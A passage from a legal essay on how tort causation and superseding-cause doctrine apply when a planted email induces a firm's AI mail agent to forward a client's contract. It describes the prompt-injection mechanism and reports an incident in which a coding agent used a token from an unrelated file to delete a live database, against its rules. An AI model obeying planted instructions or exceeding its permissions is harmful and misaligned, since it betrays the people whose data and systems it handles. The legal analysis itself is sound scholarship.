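Under the NESS test, the stranger's message caused the deletion and the clear-out did not. The message was part of a complete set when the agent deleted the file. The clear-out's set was never complete, because the agent did not reach the contract on its list while the contract still existed. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, analyses a case with this structure, in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor waits, ready to fire if the trainee loses courage. The trainee's shot is a NESS cause of the death even though the victim was going to die anyway. If the log showed that the agent had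 deleted the contract while working down its list, before reading the message, the clear-out would be the cause instead.

Holding the stranger liable for a loss that was coming anyway may seem unfair. Wright and Puppe address this with a separate limit on liability, which they call "no worse off". A defendant who caused a harm can escape liability if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody is responsible. If the clear-out was innocent, the stranger may therefore owe nothing, as under the but-for test. But if the firm had promised the client to keep the contract for ten years, the clear-out was itself a wrong, and the stranger cannot rely on it. The stranger is then liable for the deletion under NESS, whereas under the but-for test the stranger and the firm could each escape liability by pointing to the other.

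### A flag that nobody raises and nobody would read

In the third case, the model should flag suspicious mail but doesn't, and the firm should have someone reading the flags but doesn't. If the model had raised a flag and an employee had read it, the employee would have stopped the agent.

Correcting only the developer's failure would have produced a flag that no one read, and correcting only the firm's would have left no flag to read. Neither failure is a but-for cause, so under that test the client has no claim for either. On a plain reading of NESS both are causes, because the missing flag and the missing reader were each enough to ensure that no warning reached anyone.

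Tort scholars know this puzzle from a common but inaccurate account of *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case. In that account, a rental company failed to repair a car's brakes, the driver never tried to use them, and the car hit a pedestrian. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the collision on its own. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, an email to other private lawyers, Wright (2025) concedes having misdescribed the case, as others had. The court actually found too little evidence that the brakes were defective.

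Wright has never been satisfied that both failures were causes, but has changed position on which one was. In 2011 Wright argued that it was the driver's failure to press the pedal, because braking is a process and that was the first step to break down. More recently Wright has argued that it was the rental company's failure. On this view, the cause is whichever omission first made it certain that the braking would fail, since one cannot "cause the failure of an already failed causal process".

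Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, is not convinced by either version. The brakes work only if the company repairs them and the driver presses the pedal. Swapping the two conditions leaves that statement unchanged, so a definition that counts one failure as a cause should count the other. Wright argued for the driver by analogy with a fielder who catches a ball heading for a window. Fischer finds it implausible that the fielder saved the window if there is a brick wall between them, and thinks brakes that could never have worked are more like the wall.

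The disagreement affects the client's claim. On Wright's 2011 reasoning, the developer is the only cause because flagging comes before reading. On the newer reasoning, the answer depends on whose omission came first. If the developer released a model that could not flag mail at all, and the firm adopted it later, the developer's omission came first. If the model usually flagged such messages but missed this one, and the firm had never appointed a reader, the firm's omission came first. It seems odd that the client's claim against either should depend on this, and I think Fischer's symmetrical answer is better here.

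Fischer also suggests looking for evidence that would break the symmetry. One party may have had another way to prevent the harm. A driver who could have steered around the pedestrian is a cause whether or not the brakes worked. Likewise, the firm is a cause if it could have required approval for all outgoing mail, since that would have worked without any flags. Or one failure may have led to the other. If employees stopped checking for flags because the model never raised any, they would have read flags from a model that did, so the developer's failure is an ordinary but-for cause.

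A better design can also remove the redundancy. In 2025 a Florida jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a crash. The driver had bent down to pick up a phone and overridden the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. For Wright, Tesla's failure to make the car stop was a but-for cause, because a car that stops by itself does not need an attentive driver. In the same way, if reasonable care required the developer's model to refuse the stranger's instruction rather than only flag it, the firm's failure to read the flags is no defence for the developer.

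### Thousands of training documents

Suppose the model obeys the stranger because of what it learned in training. Its training data includes 10,000 documents in which somebody carries out an order found in a text, and any 6,000 of them would have produced the same tendency. The numbers are invented to illustrate the redundancy, and real training is less tidy than a simple count.

Removing any one of the 10,000 documents changes nothing, so under the but-for test none of them is a cause, although together they plainly had an effect. Under the NESS test, every document is a cause, because each belongs to a set of 6,000 that is sufficient for the effect and would not be sufficient without it. The same reasoning applies to the drops of poison, and to three discharges into a river when any two would have exceeded the limit.

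Courts have accepted claims like this. Wright and Puppe cite *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York pollution case, and *Paroline v. United States* (2014). In *Paroline* the US Supreme Court treated one man's possession of images of a child's abuse as a cause of the harm she suffered from knowing that many people had them. The justices described such tests as "a kind of legal fiction", although Wright and Puppe think the Court essentially applied the NESS test.

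Wright and Puppe disagree about contributions of unequal size. Suppose one large collection supplied 6,000 of the documents, which was enough alone, and a blogger supplied one more. Wright would describe the collection as containing "at least 5,999" documents, which is true, and then add the blogger's to complete the set, making the blogger a cause. Puppe doesn't allow a condition to be described as smaller than it was to make room for another, so on Puppe's version the blogger is not a cause.

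This hardly matters for an ordinary blogger, because writing a blog post isn't careless, and Wright and Puppe note that courts generally deny liability for contributions that are trivial compared with another. It would matter if somebody had planted the page to corrupt the model. On Wright's view, that person contributed to the client's loss even though the model would have behaved identically without the page. None of this helps the developer, which chose the whole collection and could have chosen different pages or trained the model differently.

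Beckers proves that, in a formal version of the NESS test, every but-for cause is also a NESS cause. NESS therefore never shortens the list of causes that the but-for test produces, and in redundant cases it adds more. In Fumerton and Kress's example, a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. Bill Gates's failure to supervise the switchman is also a NESS cause of the collision. Defenders of the but-for test face the same complaint that their test counts too many causes, and Fumerton and Kress give the same answer as they do, that other parts of the law decide which causes matter for liability.

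### NESS, CNESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to state such tests precisely enough for a program to apply. They describe a case with variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For the two campers, the equation would be that the house burns if either fire reaches it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) compares several definitions by looking for cases in which they fail.

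Direct NESS is the three-part definition above without chains. It fails when two assassins shoot and the faster one's bullet makes the victim collapse, so that the other bullet misses. Firing a gun guarantees a death only if the bullet hits, and the hit is sufficient even if the firing is left out. So the faster assassin's shot is not a direct cause of the death. Adding chains solves this, because the shot causes the hit and the hit causes the death.

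But when NESS causes are chained together, a decision not to do harm can count as a cause of that harm. Suppose the faster assassin decides not to shoot. The victim then doesn't collapse, so the slower assassin's bullet hits and kills. Each step is a NESS cause of the next, so the decision not to shoot is a cause of the death. The same problem arises in the mail case if the agent stops reading after it has forwarded a contract. If the writer of the top message decides not to send it, the agent goes on to the next message and obeys that. By NESS, the decision not to attack the firm is a cause of the leak.

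Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, adds a condition to exclude this. The cause must produce the harm along some path, and there must be an alternative that would not have produced it along that path or a shortened version of it. Not shooting led to the death through the absence of the first hit and the presence of the second. Shooting would have led to it through the first hit alone, which is a shortened version of that path, so not shooting is not a CNESS cause. When the assassin does shoot, the shot is still a cause, because it leads to the death through the first hit, while not shooting would have led to it through the second.

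The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential definition of this kind, and Beckers uses Halpern's later version. An event is a cause if changing it would have prevented the harm while some other facts stayed as they actually were. Several events can meet this condition jointly, and each then counts as a cause, provided no smaller group of them meets it. The definition handles the faster assassin easily because, if we hold fixed the fact that the second bullet missed, the victim would have lived without the first shot.

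The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the wrong answer in a case about a loaded gun. One person loads a gun for a second person, who doesn't fire it, and a third person shoots the prisoner only because the second did not. Under the definition, loading the unfired gun was part of the cause of death, because the prisoner would have lived if the gun had been empty and the second person had pulled the trigger. The same problem arises if a mail agent skips a spam folder containing a malicious message and therefore reads the inbox, where a different message leads it to forward the contract. Under the definition, the unread spam is a cause of the leak.

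The definition can also exclude people who should count as causes. In a case that Beckers takes from other critics, a gang leader orders a member to join in a shooting, both fire, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Under the definition, the leader is a cause of the death but the obedient member is not.

| Possible cause of the death | Sensible answer | Direct NESS | NESS | CNESS | Halpern–Pearl |
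|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faster assassin's shot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The faster assassin's decision not to shoot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The obedient gang member's shot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

CNESS gives the right result in all four cases, but it gives awkward results in others. Suppose an employee chooses whether the agent reads the inbox or a backup copy of it, and the stranger's message is in both. The choice changes only the route to the leak, but it is still a CNESS cause because the path through the inbox differs from the path through the backup. Beckers's definition is meant to count differences in how the harm came about, but few people would say that choosing the inbox caused the leak. This would seldom matter in court, since the choice isn't careless.

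### Does "sufficient" already presuppose causation?

Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright's test depends on the word "sufficient", which can't be explained within the test. Suppose the mail server writes "attachment sent outside the firm" in its log an instant before each such email leaves. Given how the software works, that log entry guarantees that the contract is about to leave. But the entry doesn't cause the email to leave, because the agent's command produced both. If "sufficient" only means that the laws of nature let us infer the harm, then the log entry passes the test. Porter and colleagues, who adopt NESS as their test of causal responsibility for AI, concede that effects of a common cause probably need a more sophisticated framework.

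Preemption raises the same difficulty. Fumerton and Kress discuss a ship that cannot reach port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. A second collapsed bridge blocks it further upstream. Wright says that the second bridge would cause a delay only if the ship reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that a blocked river upstream is enough to infer that the ship won't arrive. To exclude the second bridge, Wright has to require that the set of conditions be *causally* sufficient, and this comes close to "defining causation as causation".

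In his 2011 article, Wright accepts the requirement and tries to explain it. A causal law runs in one direction, from its conditions to its result, and all of those conditions must actually have been met. The log entry fails because the law does not run from the entry to the email, and the second bridge fails because the ship never reached it. Beckers adds that the equations in a causal model serve the same purpose as causal laws. They state how each part of the system responds to the others, and the definition uses this general knowledge to find the causes of a single event.

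That answer gives up on explaining causation in non-causal terms, but a court doesn't need such an explanation. It needs to work out what happened in this case from what is generally true of mail agents. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that the test could be valuable on those terms. Wright and Puppe also reply that the but-for test presupposes causal laws as much as NESS does, since nobody can say what would have happened without the stranger's message except by relying on them.

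The remaining practical problem is finding the laws. The developer has the model's full computation, but it contains no readable rule about which messages lead to forwarding, so an investigator would have to find the pattern by experiment. Mill recommended changing one condition while holding the others constant, which is what a replay does.

### Does anything suffice when the model samples its output?

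The four cases assumed that the agent's behavior involved no chance. In the original story, the agent forwards the contract in only 30% of replays under identical conditions, because the model picks each word partly at random. The stranger's message, the employee's request, the model and the missing approval step were therefore not strictly sufficient for the leak, even together. If no set was sufficient, nothing was a necessary element of a sufficient set, and the leak had no NESS causes.

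Fumerton and Kress illustrate this objection with a bomb that destroys a house if a radioactive atom happens to decay. Planting the bomb is not sufficient for the explosion, so it fails NESS, although it passes the but-for test. They then add a second, ordinary bomb, set to go off ten minutes later if the first does not. If the first bomb goes off, planting it fails both tests, even though it obviously caused the destruction of the house.

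A straightforward reply for a language model is to include the random choice in the set. Software usually generates the "random" numbers, and they had particular values during the run, whether or not anybody recorded them. Beckers's formal definition takes the same approach, holding background noise fixed at its actual value when testing whether a set was sufficient.

Suppose a single number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, stands in for the model's many random choices. With the broad request, the agent forwards the contract if the number is below 0.30, and with the narrower request if it is below 0.10. The agent did forward the contract, so the number was below 0.30. If it was 0.22, the extra breadth of the request was necessary to complete the set. If it was 0.05, the contract would have gone out under the narrower request too, and the extra breadth contributed nothing. The NESS and but-for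 tests agree when there is no redundancy, and here both give 67%, because two thirds of the range below 0.30 lies above 0.10.

The but-for and NESS tests again give different results when there are two strangers. Suppose that either message alone makes the agent forward the contract if the number is below 0.30, and both together do so if it is below 0.40. In 100 copies of the day there are 40 leaks. In 30 of those, either message would have been enough, and the other 10 took both. Each stranger's message was necessary in only 10 of the 40 leaks, or 25%, so under the but-for test neither stranger is a factual cause on the balance of probabilities. Under NESS each stranger is a cause of all 40 leaks, as a duplicate cause in 30 and a joint one in 10.

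This reply would not work for a fundamentally random process, like the radioactive bomb. There, Puppe would ask whether a condition helps to explain the probability of the harm, and would count it as a cause if it raised that probability and the harm followed. The employee's broad request would then be a cause of every leak, including those that a narrower request would also have produced. Wright rejects this approach because it treats any increase in risk as a cause, which is also the objection to extending *Fairchild*.

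Wright and Puppe also deny that a percentage for a class of similar cases, however high, can prove what caused a particular harm, citing a 2011 decision of the UK Supreme Court. They hold that a court must come to believe, from concrete evidence about the event, that the cause was at work. On their view, the 67% for the employee's request would not be enough, even though it exceeds one half. The client would need evidence about that run, such as a log of the random numbers.

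## The case that the injector's act supersedes earlier causes

The but-for and NESS tests both count the firm and the developer among the causes of the forwarded contract. Either company can accept this and still argue that it should not have to pay, because a stranger committed a deliberate crime after the company made its mistake, and the client should seek compensation only from the stranger. An intervening cause is a later event that helps bring about a harm. Most intervening causes do not change anyone's liability, but a superseding cause relieves earlier actors of theirs. English judges often call a superseding cause a *novus actus interveniens*, or say that it broke the chain of causation.

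### Free and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré gave this argument its best-known theoretical basis. On their account of ordinary causal talk, people trace a harm back through natural events and the acts of people who did not know what they were doing, and stop at a free, deliberate and informed act intended to bring the harm about. Suppose one person drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and starts a small fire. As it is dying, somebody else pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Most people would say the second person caused the forest fire. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, they would say the first person did.

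The stranger in the mail case fits the description well. The stranger wrote the message freely, knew what they were asking for, and wanted the contract. Working back from the leak, we come to the agent, then to the employee, who did not know the message was there, and then to the stranger. We stop there, before reaching the firm's settings or the developer's training.

English courts sometimes apply the principle strictly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to an adult, who injected it and died. The House of Lords quashed the man's manslaughter conviction because the user had freely made an informed choice to inject the drug. *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), a civil case, is closer to the forwarded contract. An accountant's partner carelessly left a client's letter at the offices of the company it discussed. The company's manager read it and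 told the people it defamed, who won damages from the client. The House of Lords held that the accountant did not have to reimburse the client for those damages. Lord Sumner's general rule was that a person at fault is not responsible for an injury that a stranger deliberately chooses to inflict.

In another line of cases, courts have reached similar results by holding that the careless party owed no duty of care. Coulson (2021) reviews these cases in *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP*. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged the buildings next door. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners had no duty to keep vandals out, since they did not know of earlier vandalism and the building was not an obvious fire risk. In *Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009), a council warned a violent tenant that he might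 lose his home, but did not tell the neighbour whom the tenant had repeatedly threatened to kill. The tenant fatally attacked the neighbour, and the council was not liable. Lord Hope explained that foreseeing a crime does not in itself create a duty to prevent it.

Lord Hoffmann had defended this reluctance in *Stovin v Wise* (1996) by arguing that a duty to protect others intrudes on people's freedom more than a duty to take care in what they choose to do. But in the same passage he distinguished someone who does nothing from a driver who fails to brake, whose omission is part of the driving. A firm that runs a mail agent without an approval step looks more like the driver, and so does a company that trains a model badly. Both have a better chance arguing that the injector's crime intervened than that they merely failed to act.

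### The Taskforce on bad actors

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or that party could and should have prevented the misuse. The Taskforce adds that the more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise.

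Freshfields report the Taskforce's analogy with a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some buyers will misuse its knives. The criminal's independent decision is still likely to break the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the injury. A&O Shearman doubt that the analogy is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model can have far more serious and widespread consequences.

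The analogy has another weakness in the mail case, because it suits a criminal who uses an AI system, for example to write fraudulent letters. Here the firm used the agent for its own business, and the stranger turned it against the firm's client. A closer comparison is a lock that opens for any key. Its manufacturer can hardly excuse the defect by saying that burglars choose to burgle, since customers buy locks because of burglars. The developer can reply that it sold a general-purpose language model and never promised security. That reply has some force, but less for a developer that advertises its model for agents that read strangers' mail.

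The second exception also covers much of the firm's position. The firm could have prevented the forwarding by requiring approval, so the Taskforce's view protects it only if it had no good reason to require approval. The general rule about bad actors is therefore little help to a firm that carelessly left out that step.

### When the crime is the reason for the precaution

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went to fetch wallpaper, leaving the house empty and the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole valuables. Under Lord Sumner's rule, the thief's free choice would have protected the decorator from liability, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. Lord Justice Tucker explained, in a passage Alexi reproduces from a later Canadian judgment, that the negligence lay in failing to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened".

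This does not reduce the thief's responsibility. A criminal court would attribute the loss to the thief's deliberate act, not to the open door. A civil court considering the decorator's duty can attribute the same loss to the decorator's negligence, because the duty was to keep thieves out. This conflicts with Hart and Honoré's view that the deliberate act ends the causal inquiry. They accepted that someone who gives a criminal an opportunity may be liable, but on a separate ground from causing the harm.

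American law has rules that reflect this point. The table paraphrases four sections of the American Law Institute's Restatements, two from the Second (1965) and two from the Third (2010).

| Section | Rule |
|---|---|
| Second Restatement, 448 | A third person's intentional tort or crime is a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity, unless the defendant realised or should have realised that it might do so and that somebody might take it |
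| Second Restatement, 449 | If the likelihood of a third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless, the act does not prevent liability, whether it is innocent, negligent or criminal |
| Third Restatement, 19 | Conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct |
| Third Restatement, 34 | When an independent act also causes the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful |

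Section 448 of the Second Restatement starts from the rule that a stranger's deliberate crime supersedes the firm's carelessness, then makes an exception. Section 449 removes the defence where the firm was careless because such a crime was likely. The Third Restatement has no special rule that deliberate crimes supersede. Section 19 covers the crime at the breach stage, before causation. Under section 34, a court then compares the harm with the risks that made the firm's conduct careless, as it would if a storm had intervened.

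The defence can still succeed under section 34. Suppose the firm was doing maintenance on its mail server that evening, knew that the agent might send messages twice, and carelessly forgot to switch it off. The agent then read the stranger's message and forwarded the contract. This would not have happened if the agent had been off, because a filter would have removed the message by morning. The firm's carelessness therefore passes the but-for test, but leaving the agent on was careless because of the risk of duplicate emails, which is different from the risk of theft.

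The principle behind *Stansbie* may also cover a visitor with no contract. The architect in *Rushbond* was inspecting an empty cinema for a prospective tenant and left a side door unlocked for about an hour. On the owner's account, an intruder got in during that time and later started a fire that caused about £6.5 million of damage. The first-instance judge struck out the claim, reasoning that the unlocked door at most gave the intruder an opportunity to get in and did not cause the fire. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to proceed. Coulson thought it significant that the architect's firm admitted some increase in the risk, which only the architect could have caused, by disabling the alarm and leaving the door unlocked. Because the claim had not yet gone to trial, the case establishes only that such a claim is arguable.

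### The stolen employee data

The closest precedent for the mail case is *Dittman v. UPMC* (Baer, 2018). Employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a hospital system, alleged that criminals broke into its computers, stole the names, social security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees, and used the data to file fraudulent tax returns. UPMC had required employees to provide this data as a condition of their jobs, and they alleged that it had failed to encrypt the data properly or set up adequate firewalls.

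The trial court dismissed the negligence claim and the Superior Court affirmed. The majority cited the rule that a third party's crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the situation was likely. The rule as quoted in the dissent (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 2017) is worded almost the same as section 448. The majority accepted that data breaches are generally foreseeable, but thought the usefulness of storing records electronically outweighed the risk. It also saw no need to make employers pay for more security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether. Judge Musmanno replied in dissent that a duty of care doesn't have to prevent all harm.

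Pennsylvania's Supreme Court sided with the employees. Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling* quotes its finding that the breach was "within the scope of the risk created by" UPMC, so the hackers' crimes did not relieve UPMC of its duty. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018) describes the same passage as a finding that the crime was not a superseding cause. Both descriptions are fair, because the duty in such a case is to guard against the crime.

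The decision is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the court was reviewing a dismissal and had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. It decided only that the hackers' crime was not enough to end the case before anyone had heard the evidence. It did not decide whether UPMC had been careless or whether better security would have kept these hackers out.

### The firm's defence

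The firm resembles both UPMC and the decorator. It had a relationship with the client, held the client's confidential document, and connected that document to a system that strangers could reach by email. If the firm should have required approval for outgoing mail, a court would have to ask why that approval was needed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approval step would stop twenty bad messages a year, fifteen that the agent sent to the wrong person by mistake and five that strangers induced. Planted instructions cause only a quarter of these messages, but under section 449 they need only be one of the hazards, so the stranger's crime doesn't excuse the firm. If nobody had any reason to expect planted instructions, the step would exist only to catch clerical errors, and the firm could argue that theft is a different hazard. Even then it might lose under section 34, because a court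 could describe the risk as confidential papers reaching the wrong people, which is what happened. How broadly to describe a risk is a matter of judgement.

The firm could also argue, as the Superior Court did, that no precaution is complete. In the invented replays, the agent forwards the contract in 1% of runs even with the approval step, but in 30% without it, so the client can reasonably expect the firm to reduce the risk to 1%.

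The order of events also makes this argument difficult for the firm. The firm made its careless choice before the stranger's message arrived, but the missing approval step would have operated after the message arrived and before the contract left. That was the last point at which anyone could have stopped the leak, so it is hard to describe the omission as a distant background condition that the stranger's act superseded. The employee's position is more unusual, because the message was already in the inbox when the employee made the request. A court might still treat the message as intervening, since it did nothing until the agent read it, but an employee who had no warning about broad requests has the simpler defence that they were not careless.

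The firm's best remaining argument is that it may have to pay the full 100,000 euros for failing to check its outgoing mail, because the stranger who stole the contract on purpose has vanished. American law can require this. Under section 14 of the Institute's volume on apportionment, a party liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort must cover the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Treating the crime as a superseding cause would spare the firm but leave the whole loss with the client, who did nothing careless. If the firm would pay too much, reducing its share would be a better remedy than removing its liability.

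### The developer's defence

Under section 449, the defence works worse for the developer, even though the developer looks further from the crime. A court could fault the developer for supplying a model that too readily obeys instructions in retrieved text. That weakness is worrying mainly because people will plant such instructions. So if the developer was careless at all, it failed to guard against exactly what the stranger did.

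Defendants sometimes complain that this reasoning is circular, because it presupposes a duty to guard against crime and then uses that duty to show that the crime is no excuse. They are partly right. The risk rule can't establish that the developer owed the client a duty or failed to take reasonable care. It only prevents the developer from using the crime to escape liability after a court has found both. The developer therefore needs to win on duty or breach, where it has better arguments than the firm does.

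The developer had no contract with the client, never dealt with it, and may never have heard of it. Courts that make people guard against strangers' crimes usually point to a relationship, such as the decorator's contract or UPMC's demand for its employees' data. The client's loss is also purely financial, and English courts seldom allow a negligence claim for such a loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Pennsylvania has been more generous since *Dittman*, which allows such claims when the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract.

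The client might also rely on the exception that Lord Goff recognised in *Smith v Littlewoods* for a defendant who negligently creates a source of danger that third parties may foreseeably set off. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis for a model without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. The firm also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the broker owed a duty of care on this basis. The case helps the client somewhat, though a ship with a known destination is a more definite danger than a model with thousands of uses.

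If the developer warned customers to require approval for outgoing mail, and the firm read the warning and ignored it, the developer may also argue that the firm's informed decision superseded the developer's own mistake. Carelessness by a later party usually doesn't supersede an earlier mistake, and section 449 covers negligent acts as well as criminal ones. The defence would be weak if the developer expected customers to skip the approval step, but stronger if it had good reason to rely on its warning, mainly because the warning is evidence that it took care. A separate theory of responsibility, based on authority, addresses how much each company's control over the agent should count.

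So a developer is more likely than the firm to avoid liability, but for reasons that have little to do with the stranger's free choice. Whether either company should have expected a planted instruction depends on what people knew about prompt injection at the time.

### An instruction that nobody meant

Now suppose an honest supplier sent the message, and the agent mistook an old line in the thread for an instruction and forwarded the client's contract. The client again loses 100,000 euros.

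Replays would give the supplier the same 100% on the but-for test as the thief, because without the supplier's message the agent never forwards the contract. But the supplier wasn't careless and isn't liable. Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't apply, since the supplier did not mean to cause the leak, so we can trace the harm back past the supplier to the firm and the developer. The firm and the developer can't rely on Section 448 either, because it covers only intentional torts and crimes, and the supplier committed neither.

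This creates a problem for the defence in the original story. The model, the missing approval step and the client's loss are identical in the two cases. If the thief's crime superseded the firm's carelessness, the firm would have to pay if the email was clumsy but not if it was malicious. Sections 449 and 34 treat the two cases alike, provided that the precaution was meant to prevent both. That is a good reason to prefer them, since the firm made the same mistake each time and had no influence over who wrote to it.

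The defence would also be hard to prove, because the log records the message but not what its author wanted, and the author may be impossible to find. In an intermediate case, a marketer might write text to make mail agents forward a brochure to their users' contacts, and the firm's agent might send the client's contract along with it. The marketer acted deliberately but did not intend the leak, so on Hart and Honoré's account the act would not break the causal chain, although a thief's almost identical message would break it.

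The law firms' summaries of the Taskforce's Statement don't mention a rule for innocent text. The closest they come is the Statement's treatment of harm that AI causes by "acting autonomously". Pinsent Masons quote the view that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for such harm "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This category seems to fit an agent that misreads an old line in an email, because the mistake is the agent's own. The Taskforce would then presume against liability if a thief wrote the line and in favour of it if a supplier did. A prompt injection arguably falls under both presumptions, because a bad actor exploits the agent by getting it to act on its own.

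The shares also change when there is no thief. If both the firm and the developer were careless, they divide the whole loss, because no third wrongdoer bears part of it. If neither was careless, the client has no negligence claim and bears the loss.

### The agent's own choice

The firm and the developer might instead blame the agent, which left the contract alone in 70% of the unchanged replays. They could argue that all the human contributions were the same in those runs, so the agent's own choice made the difference on the day of the leak.

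The chance that the agent would forward the contract is not an excuse, because running the agent without approval was careless partly because of that chance. If a car's brakes fail on three days out of ten, the manufacturer can't defend itself by pointing to the other seven. Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't help either. They had human beings in mind, and tracing the cause back only as far as a free human act leaves somebody to hold responsible. An agent is not a legal person, so if its choice superseded all earlier causes, the client could not recover from anyone.

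The Taskforce is less sure of the theory than of the result. According to Freshfields, it regards an AI's autonomous acts as closer in substance to human decisions, but recognises that there may then be no one to hold legally responsible. Mandagere notes that the comparison with children applies even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. Someone who carelessly leaves a young child with matches can't avoid liability on the ground that the child decided to strike one.

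The comparison with a child may not last. Courts treat a child's choice differently from an adult's because the child understands less, and some agents now understand email fraud better than most office workers. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce concedes that courts may struggle to impose liability on AI providers at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. The argument from legal personality is safer because it doesn't depend on how capable an agent is.

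California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers the developer and the firm, and probably the employee as well. Defendants may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

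In the mail case, therefore, the firm couldn't defend itself before a Californian jury by saying that the agent did it. It could still use replays to show that an approval step would have made no difference, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the stranger's message. It could also ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the stranger or the developer. The section still lets it argue that the stranger's crime was a superseding cause, because that defence blames a person. The section doesn't make anyone liable, so the client would still have to prove negligence or some other claim. Its effect may be modest, since courts already had good reasons to reject the defence that the agent did it, but it saves claimants from arguing the point.

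Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he rejected the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" and compared them to a hammer. He also said that when companies claimed their agents had broken loose, the audit trails showed that someone had instructed the agents.

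That last claim is too general. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the company's live database, in about nine seconds. Nobody had told it to delete the volume, and its written rules forbade it. But the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform asked for no confirmation, so people had still given the agent the power to do the damage. Brinsa also points out that Ferguson's remarks state enforcement policy and are not backed by a statute or court decision.

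The hammer comparison also fits the mail case poorly because Ferguson said that whoever wielded the hammer should bear the consequences, and here the stranger arguably wielded it. Denying that the agent is an independent actor doesn't tell us which of the people around it should be liable. Ferguson's earlier views suggest some sympathy for the developer. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and argued that a provider is not liable merely because customers could misuse its product. On Brinsa's reading, Ferguson would hold the provider responsible if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use the product to break the law.

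Other laws depend on somebody's intent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are badly suited to harm done by autonomous agents, because they require a person to have acted intentionally. The stranger had that intent in the case of the forwarded contract. When an agent acts on a supplier's old email, or deletes a database that nobody told it to touch, there may be no one who intended the harm, and the victim is then left with claims such as negligence, which don't require intent.

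## The case for assigning responsibility by control and authority

An employer usually has to pay if a delivery driver knocks somebody down while making deliveries, but not if the driver has taken the van to the seaside for the day. The difference depends on whether the driver was still doing the employer's job, and has little to do with what caused the accident. Some writers want courts to treat AI agents similarly, by asking whose authorised task the harmful step was part of and who controlled how the agent carried it out. They expect courts to find most of the answer in the agent's log.

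### Yao's three kinds of interaction

California has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that this does not tell a court how to divide responsibility among the people involved. Yao looks for the point at which the agent departed from the task someone had authorised. This approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when each intends the joint activity, their plans fit together and they respond to one another. Yao doesn't think AI systems can do this, but agents imitate it well enough that users delegate to them as they would to a competent partner. Harm follows when the agent departs from the plan the user believes they share.

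Yao sorts interactions into three types. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, and the ordinary law of defective products applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its own subgoals or takes steps without checking them with the user. One incident can contain more than one type, so a court should classify the particular step that did the harm, by putting four questions to the log:

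1. Did a person give the agent an overall objective?
2. Can the harmful step be traced back to that objective, as a means to an end, through the subgoals the agent declared or the tools it called?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible, affected third parties or had legal consequences?

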